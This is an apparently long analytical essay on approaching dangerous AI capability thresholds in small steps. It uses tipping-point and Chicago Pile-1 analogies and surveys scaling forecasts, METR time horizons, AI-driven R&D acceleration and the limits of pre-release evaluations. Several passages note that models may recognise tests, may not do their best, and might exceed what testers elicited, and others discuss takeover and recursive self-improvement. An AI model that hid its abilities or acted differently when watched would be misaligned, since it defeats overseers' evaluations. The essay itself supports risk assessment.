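At the same average pace, jumps are always worse than smooth drift, and bigger jumps are worse than smaller ones. The six-month schedule is safe because the waiting cuts the average pace to a third. But a single jump of more than 1 would tip this system no matter how long the wait before it.

For cyberattacks, the lag might be the gap between the flaws that AI can find and the flaws that defenders have repaired. Nobody has measured its recovery rate or tipping point, so the numbers in the table can't be used to work out how many months a developer should wait. But in the example, speeding up the recovery also makes steps safer. If the system recovered at 1 per month instead of 0.5, jumps of 0.8 every two months would peak at about 0.93 and be safe. Giving defenders early access to a model could speed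 up recovery if they use the time to fix flaws.

In Barak's scenario of AI systems that train their successors ever faster, there would be almost no recovery between steps.

Developers who can wait don't always agree that they should. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but a pause can be useful for the world's recovery as well as for a company's safeguards.

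### Turning back in time

Someone who crosses a threshold may still be able to go back. In the simple equation, a system just past the threshold doesn't collapse at once. It takes about 31 time units to pass through the region where its equilibrium used to be when μ = 0.01, and about 16 when μ = 0.04. If μ drops below 0 again soon enough, the system recovers.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, work out how soon is soon enough. For a small, slow overshoot, the system avoids tipping if

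d × R × t² ≤ 16,

where R is the greatest distance past the threshold, t is the time spent past it, and d is a constant that depends on how sharply the system's recovery slows near the threshold. An overshoot four times as large halves the time allowed.

They test this on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which warms the land further and strengthens the wind. If haze or changes in land cover reflect too much sunlight, this feedback fails and the monsoon shuts down. In the model, the threshold is about 53% of sunlight reflected, compared with 47% today. The monsoon survives about 30 years above the threshold if the share peaks half a percentage point over it, but only about 15 years if the share peaks two points over.

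Large overshoots must be reversed sooner than the inverse-square law predicts. In *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) consider a system that jumps past its threshold, stays there and then jumps back. If it overshoots by a fifth of its starting distance below the threshold, it can stay there for about 5.1 time units without tipping. If it overshoots by five times its starting distance, which is 25 times as far, the inverse-square law would allow about 1.0 units, but the true limit is less than 0.4.

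The law also assumes that people can reverse whatever is pushing the system. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, study cases in which one system pushes another, such as a collapse of the Atlantic circulation affecting the Amazon rainforest. Whether the second system also tips depends on how strongly the two are connected and how quickly each changes. Once the circulation is pushing the rainforest, people may no longer be able to protect the rainforest by acting on the climate. They may also get little notice. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues find that when a slow system tips a faster one, warnings for the faster one typically come only while the slow one is already tipping.

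A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did in July when it cut off staff access to its long-task model, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model. Effects that outlast the model, such as stolen passwords or an attack method that people have learned to use without it, fall between these two cases in how easily they can be reversed. The time available to reverse them starts when the harm begins to spread, and the developer may not know when that was.

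### Chicago Pile-1

People have successfully approached a dangerous threshold in deliberate steps before. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows by itself. After a thousand generations, a thousand neutrons become fewer than one if k is 0.99 and about 21 million if k is 1.01.

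Fermi's team had a theory of how k depends on the materials and the size of the pile. They had also built thirty smaller piles, none large enough to sustain a reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). Even so, they made the dangerous mistake of overestimating how large the pile had to be. They even ordered a balloon-cloth tent so that they could pump out the air if the reaction was too weak. Before the pile was half built, measurements showed that the threshold was closer than they had thought.

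*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes those measurements. The team built the pile from layers of graphite and uranium. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They used the foil's radioactivity and the size of the pile to calculate a number that would fall to zero at the threshold.

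| Layers built | Number that reaches zero at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 15 | 390 |
| 25 | 270 |
| 36 | 149 |
| 45 | 70 |
| 51 | 25 |
| 54 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two values reaches zero at about layer 56, which is where Fermi put the threshold. A line through the values at layers 36 and 45 would have put it at layer 53, so an early forecast would have erred on the safe side by predicting the threshold a few layers too soon.

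The team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before layer 56. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. On the day of the test, George Weil pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each move, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. That afternoon Weil moved the rod another foot, and the count kept climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the reaction doubled roughly every minute. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes and then ordered a safety rod in. Other rods would drop automatically if the count got too high, and one had done so before lunch because its trigger was set too low. Three men also stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

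The physics also gave the operators plenty of time. A small share of the neutrons come out late, which makes the reaction slow to respond when k is close to 1. With one of the control strips a centimetre from the critical position, Fermi found that the reaction took about four hours to settle, which is another example of critical slowing down.

AI developers have some of the control that Fermi had over his reactor. Their strongest control is shutdown, since they can stop a training run or withdraw a model from their own servers. They can also track test scores from one model to the next and estimate when a model will reach a capability threshold. But developers choose where to set that threshold. Fermi could use theory to work out from his measurements when the reaction would sustain itself, while no comparable theory links test scores to the point where attackers overwhelm defenders or an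 AI could take over.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. A small, smooth increase in the neutron multiplication factor, k, has a huge effect once k passes 1, and something similar may have happened with intelligence. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger, but only humans have been to the moon. The page argues that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold, because nobody knows exactly what caused this difference in ability.

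This seems right about general intelligence but too pessimistic about narrower dangers. Researchers can measure how quickly a model finds software flaws and how quickly companies repair them, and they could use those measurements to develop a rough theory of when attackers gain the advantage. It would be much cruder than Fermi's theory but better than a test score alone.

Fermi had two other advantages over AI developers. Uranium has no goals, so a pile behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and the problem of Bob and the dictatorship doesn't arise. His team could also cross the threshold at about half a watt, enough to prove the theory worked but too little to hurt anyone. Developers can do something similar for some dangers, for example by letting a model attack a copy of a company's network, but it is hard to see how they could do it for an AI takeover.

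### People also push natural systems

People are also pushing many natural systems towards their thresholds, so human control alone does not explain why Chicago Pile-1 was safer than the lake. Farmers decide how much fertiliser to use, and governments and companies decide which power stations to build. Lohmann notes that greenhouse gas emissions are changing conditions as fast as most parts of the Earth system can respond, or faster. This makes the climate a case of fast forcing, in which warnings may come too late, even though the emissions result from human decisions.

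People can even plan an overshoot. Sinet and colleagues mention scenarios in which global warming temporarily exceeds the Paris Agreement target and later returns to it. Turning back before it is too late would require many countries to act together over decades. Ritchie and colleagues are more hopeful about the haze over India, because it is a regional problem that could be reversed without a worldwide agreement.

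Unlike climate negotiators, Fermi had control over the whole control parameter. He could stop the pile from growing, wait overnight for a measurement, and push a rod back in. A country can choose its own emissions but not the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. AI partly resembles each case. A developer can stop its own training run, much as Fermi stopped the pile, but the ability of the world's best model depends on several developers and can keep rising while any one of them waits.

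## How large the steps are and whether they stay separate

The stepwise argument works best if the steps are small, or at least predictable. A developer who can't predict what the next model will be able to do may cross a dangerous threshold in a single training run, however carefully people decided to start it. In 2022 there seemed to be good evidence that language models improve in surprising jumps.

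### Abilities that seemed to switch on

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Arithmetic was the best-known example. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% in one with 13 billion and 80% in one with 175 billion. If the ability to add could appear this way, perhaps the ability to design a pathogen could too.

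*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A common rule, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-digit answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
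|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-digit accuracy goes from 50% to 80% has learned a lot, but its exact-match score rises only a little. At 50%, the model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear unable to add at all. The score rises sharply as per-digit accuracy goes from 80% to 99%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

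The choice of models also matters. A model with 175 billion parameters is thirteen times as large as one with 13 billion. Without any models in between, we can't tell from the scores of 8% and 80% whether the ability to add arrived suddenly or built up gradually. But a developer who goes straight from the smaller model to the larger one would be equally surprised in both cases.

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. On a few tasks, including translation from French to English, partial-credit scores also rose sharply, according to the 2025 survey. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that some of the smooth measures don't test whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. They think some abilities appear once a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below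 a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them calling this level a "tipping point". It differs from a lake's tipping point because, as with the chess computers, there is no feedback.

### When only the whole task counts

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei responded to the mirage argument by saying that in arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Many harms also depend on complete success. If an attack on a hospital's patient records takes ten steps and the attacker completes only nine, the attack fails. So an exact-match score may exaggerate how suddenly a model learns but still be a fair measure of the danger.

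Partial-credit scores are still useful for predicting the danger. Suppose a model gets each of the ten steps right 80% of the time, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last. The chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 35%, then 60%, then 78%. The second model would alarm a developer who had measured only completed attacks, but measuring the steps would have let them calculate the whole series in advance.

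This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but real tasks often have one step that is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model succeeds at nine steps 99% of the time and at the tenth only 5% of the time. Its average success rate per step is about 90%, but it completes the attack less than 5% of the time. If the next model succeeds at the tenth step 90% of the time, the average rises to only 98%, while the chance of completing the attack rises to 82%. Anyone watching only the average would miss this jump, so it is better to watch the hardest step.

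### Forecasting a model before training it

Developers would have less to fear from large steps if they could predict a model's abilities before training it. They often use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of small training runs and extended to a large one. Scaling laws predict training loss fairly well, but specific abilities are harder to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it got worse, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Results on the same test could also differ between studies. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, scores followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in another.

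Some of this unpredictability may come from researchers training small models badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The best training settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters after each batch, differ by model size. The researchers couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Most researchers try far fewer than 256. Even with good tuning, small errors grow as the forecast extends to larger models, and researchers can't tell from a forecast of loss which abilities a model will have.

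The most encouraging result comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Small models score close to zero on hard tests, so there is no trend to extend to larger models. The researchers therefore gave the models hints. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even weak models got some questions right. Scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so the researchers could fit one formula to the scores and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

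Across several families of models and three tests, forecasting with hints cut the median error in predicting the largest model's score from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a forecast based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the large model's computing power came within 3 points of its 25.9% score on school maths problems. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. In another case, an ordinary scaling law predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

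The method has weaknesses that matter for safety. Only one of the model families was designed for this kind of forecasting, with models of many sizes trained using the same recipe. Even in that family, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the researchers mostly used one training run at each size instead of several. Frontier developers usually change the recipe as well as the size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that trends found in controlled experiments often fail to hold because of differences in how developers train their models.

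Hints also require a correct solution. A developer could use a known software flaw to forecast how well its next model will exploit flaws of that kind, but it has no solution for an attack nobody has thought of. Van Adrichem and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on tests of dangerous abilities, though they think someone should.

### How far apart frontier models are

If forecasts are unreliable, the size of the step from one model to the next matters more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, it takes about 20 months to grow thirteenfold, the gap between the two GPT-3 models.

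Developers release models more often than every 20 months. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published measurements of six models from three developers between February 4 and May 8, 2026, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times human experts on each task, mostly in software, and estimates the length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In a January 2026 update, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four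 months. The table shows what these rates imply for models two and a half months apart.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, at 4.5 times a year | 4.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8 times | 1.5 times |

So the typical step is modest, but some steps are larger. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. That 2.4-fold increase equals roughly nine months of progress at the older rate, or five at the newer one. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that prediction was much too low.

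But the size of that step is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might be barely better than Opus 4.5 or about thirteen times better. METR ran short of long tasks and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

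We know the pace of progress better than we know how capable models are now, as if we knew how quickly a lake's nutrient load was rising but not what it was today. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every four months, that is about five months of progress, or the time Anthropic takes to release two models.

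The gap between tests and real work may be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

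Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to calling any step large or small. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no scale of AI capability has units like that. A small rise in a test score could mean a big change in what a model can do, or hardly any. I think this is right about capability in general, but a developer worried about one danger doesn't need a universal scale. It can ask, for example, how many of a company's software flaws each model finds and how many the company can repair in a month.

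The history of other technologies is somewhat reassuring, because large jumps in progress seem to be rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it is worth. A jump in chess programs in 2007, for instance, was worth a little over five years. AI Impacts had verified only around five jumps of more than about ten years when it wrote this, though it hadn't finished looking. It was also unconvinced by the arguments that AI would be an exception.

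But ten years is a very high bar in a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies them by more than 100,000. A jump worth one year at the four-month rate would multiply them by eight. That could easily take a model past a capability threshold, but it would fall far short of counting as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to something, such as the first time any model completes a particular attack. It argues that if such a first were important, some broader measure would usually jump as well.

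### Smaller steps inside a training run

Since developers can test checkpoints during a run, how far a model moves between tests depends on how often they test it.

Suppose a new model will use four times as much computing power as the last one. If the developer tests only the finished model, it takes the whole fourfold step at once. If it tests a checkpoint each time computing power has grown by 20%, starting from the old model's level, eight tests cover the same range, and the developer can stop after any of them. Proportional spacing makes sense because scaling laws usually depend on the ratio between two amounts of computing power.

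Testing a checkpoint can make the finished model look weaker than it will be. Developers usually make the adjustments smaller towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run hasn't been through this stage or later reinforcement learning. The developer therefore needs to allow for some improvement after the checkpoint, or finish training a copy of it and test that.

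There may also be warning signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. All of them learned to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, but at slightly different times. Each model first developed a simpler internal mechanism that the skill builds on. The timing of this mechanism predicted the timing of the skill almost perfectly, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the skill appeared. The training loss predicted the order in which the models learned the skill just as well, but gave almost no advance notice.

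This is a better early-warning signal than most lakes provide, but it works only when researchers know which mechanism comes before which skill. Howe tested it on small models and specific skills. Nobody has found a similar precursor for the ability to run a cyberattack.

Developers also increasingly build a frontier model through several training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that many laws are based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from ever larger pretraining runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. If developers get more of their gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, the steps may become smaller and more frequent, and regulators will find it harder to tell which ones need a gate.

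### Updates every two hours

Some models learn from the people using them, which makes the steps very small. One example, described in September 2025, is the Tab model in the coding tool Cursor. It suggests a programmer's next edit, and reinforcement learning rewards it for suggestions that users accept. Cursor releases a checkpoint, collects data on how users respond, and uses the data to train the next checkpoint. At the time, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

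METR says that evaluating a model usually takes at least one to two weeks. If a model changed every two hours, it would be updated 84 times during a one-week evaluation, and the results would describe a version that was no longer in use.

People still control such a system, since they design the reward and can switch off the updates. But they choose the procedure once, not each step. They are more like a farmer who sets a fertiliser pump to run all year than like Fermi's team, who added a layer of graphite and waited overnight for a measurement.

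Each update is probably too small to matter by itself, and a model that suggests edits can't do much harm. The risk with a more capable model would be that many small changes add up. To address this, a developer could measure how much the model has changed since its last full evaluation and pause updates when it has changed too much. This would bring back gates, spaced by the amount of change instead of by training runs.

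### How much AI research AI now does

The steps could also merge because AI speeds up the work of building the next model. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wasn't yet significantly speeding up the company's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

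A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be making each researcher more productive without yet changing the overall trend, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile completely.

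Anthropic let METR staff spend eleven weeks reviewing its internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

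METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

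A twofold speed-up halves the time between steps of a given size, but it leads to a runaway only if AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of AI ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 1.2/1.5, or 80%, as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.2, and however many follow, they would all fit within 20 months. If we swap the two numbers, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last and progress slows down.

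The dividing line is where the two effects balance, much as a chain reaction starts to grow when k passes 1. METR's estimate doesn't show which side of the line AI research is on, because it measures the current speed of progress, not how much each further improvement will add. Shortages of chips, or experiments that take a fixed time, would also slow progress at some point. Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

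For now, people make most of the important choices. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Deciding which experiment or training run is worth doing requires similar judgement. So at present it seems safer to assume that people choose the steps than that they have enough time between them. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was already shorter than the 90 days that annawang suggested developers might eventually wait before using a checkpoint internally.

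Agreeing on whether a step has crossed a threshold can take a long time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then nearly four months had passed, more than enough time for a developer working at the pace of early 2026 to release another model.

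## What tests before release can detect

Small steps are safer only if the tests between them show what has changed. Developers describe these tests in system cards, reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example, especially its section on chemical and biological weapons.

### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic starts by choosing a threat. It cares more about whether a model could help someone through the whole process of making and using a weapon than about whether the model will answer one dangerous question. The process takes knowledge and practical skill, and it can fail at many points.

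The company then decides how much help would be too much. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team working on new weapons could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

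Nobody can test either threshold directly, because that would mean making a weapon. Testers use substitute tasks instead.

| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.22 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the checks of DNA suppliers | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | "Low concern" starts at 10 of 10 |
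| Predicting and designing the function of RNA sequences | About level with the best people | 57 specialists in machine learning and biology |
| Biology experts' rating of the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help like a world-leading expert's |

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of it criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

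A model that refuses a task can also appear unable to do it. Anthropic therefore did much of its testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training to turn down harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the finished model's.

Comparing the results with the thresholds takes judgement. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. Mythos 5.1 did as well as the best people on the RNA task, but Anthropic gave more weight to what experts saw when they worked with the model, and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misreported what other scientists had found. Some of its numbers were wrong by a factor of ten or more. A team using it would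 still need an expert to catch these mistakes.

One exercise suggested the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of them on every measure. The model seems to have made up for most of the missing expertise. But the plant disease specialists weren't among the few world-leading experts that CB-2 is about.

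*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises its reliance on a few people. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a zero. With so few experts, replacing one could change the overall result. Anthropic also reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though it arranged outside reviews of some other dangers.

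Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test a model with and without its safeguards, because the right decision about what to do after testing depends on both results.

| | Safeguards reliably block dangerous requests | Safeguards often fail |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the next model needs better safeguards |
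| **Dangerous ability found** | Offer access only through the developer's own servers | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 is closest to the bottom left. Anthropic relies on filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the model's parameters. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

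### From "not shown" to "not able"

If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can break into that network, but if it fails, they know only that they couldn't get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in stages. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so the first result had greatly understated what it could do.

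Tests can also miss an ability by chance. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA task. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all eight attempts. An attacker who used that model for 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Concluding that a model can't help with an attack because it didn't do so in testing requires at least these assumptions:

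1. The testers considered the kind of attack that someone will actually try.
2. The test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as any attacker will.
4. The model did its best.
5. Nobody will later find a way to make it more capable.

The third assumption is that testers can outperform attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government. Testers have the advantage of a helpful-only model, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the parameters or finds a way around the safeguards.

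This makes "not able" easier to defend for CB-1 than for CB-2. CB-1 is about people with basic training, and professional testers should be able to outdo them. CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which might spend a year learning to use a model that Anthropic's testers used for days. Anthropic notes that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. Attackers will too, but they may have longer to practise.

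The review on LessWrong estimates that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, judging by their wages and the price of running the model. Anthropic also ran a version of the task with 24 hours of tool use instead of two, twice the text allowance, and reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic added the extra time and the reports together, so it isn't clear how much each helped, but the two-hour result was clearly below the model's limit.

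The fourth assumption is also uncertain, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may happen more often than the company believes. The third assumption is harder to defend if the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no person managed to bring out.

A failed test can be strong evidence that an ability is missing if the testers tried hard and would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far in saying that failed tests aren't strong evidence. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools reduced some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, but that its shortage of new ideas remained "even with persistent effort", which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a handful of failed attempts.

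### What a high score means in a laboratory

Tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. Success in a test shows only that a model can do the test task. Anthropic warns that its DNA task may pass designs that wouldn't produce a working virus and reject some that would, and it plans to drop the task.

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The two groups had similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

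Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. But none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

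Models at the time already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that high scores don't translate directly into laboratory skill. It is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help novices, because a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling in the share who finished, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns expert teams.

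Smaller trials on paper can be noisy too. In one Anthropic trial, participants used AI to write virology protocols, and graders counted the critical mistakes. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants averaged 5.6 critical mistakes with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with the later Mythos Preview. METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, yet people made more mistakes with the newer model. A developer can't learn much from two such results about how quickly the danger is growing.

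### From a measured buffer to a judgement

Since tests can miss abilities, a careful developer leaves a safety margin between what a model has shown and what would be dangerous. Under Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, tests were meant to give warning while dangerous abilities were still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The company would test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.

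Suppose a model passes at an effective compute of 1. Under the policy, the company could expect models to stay safe up to 6 and would test again at 4, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase. But if weak elicitation had hidden abilities worth a fivefold increase in compute, the low end of the AI Security Institute's range, the danger would begin at 6/5, or 1.2, well before the company tested again at 4. Improvements made after release can use up the margin in the same way.

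The buffer also depended on warning signs appearing in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer expected, so both appear between one test and the next. Or the same improvement may produce both at once, in which case testing more often wouldn't help.

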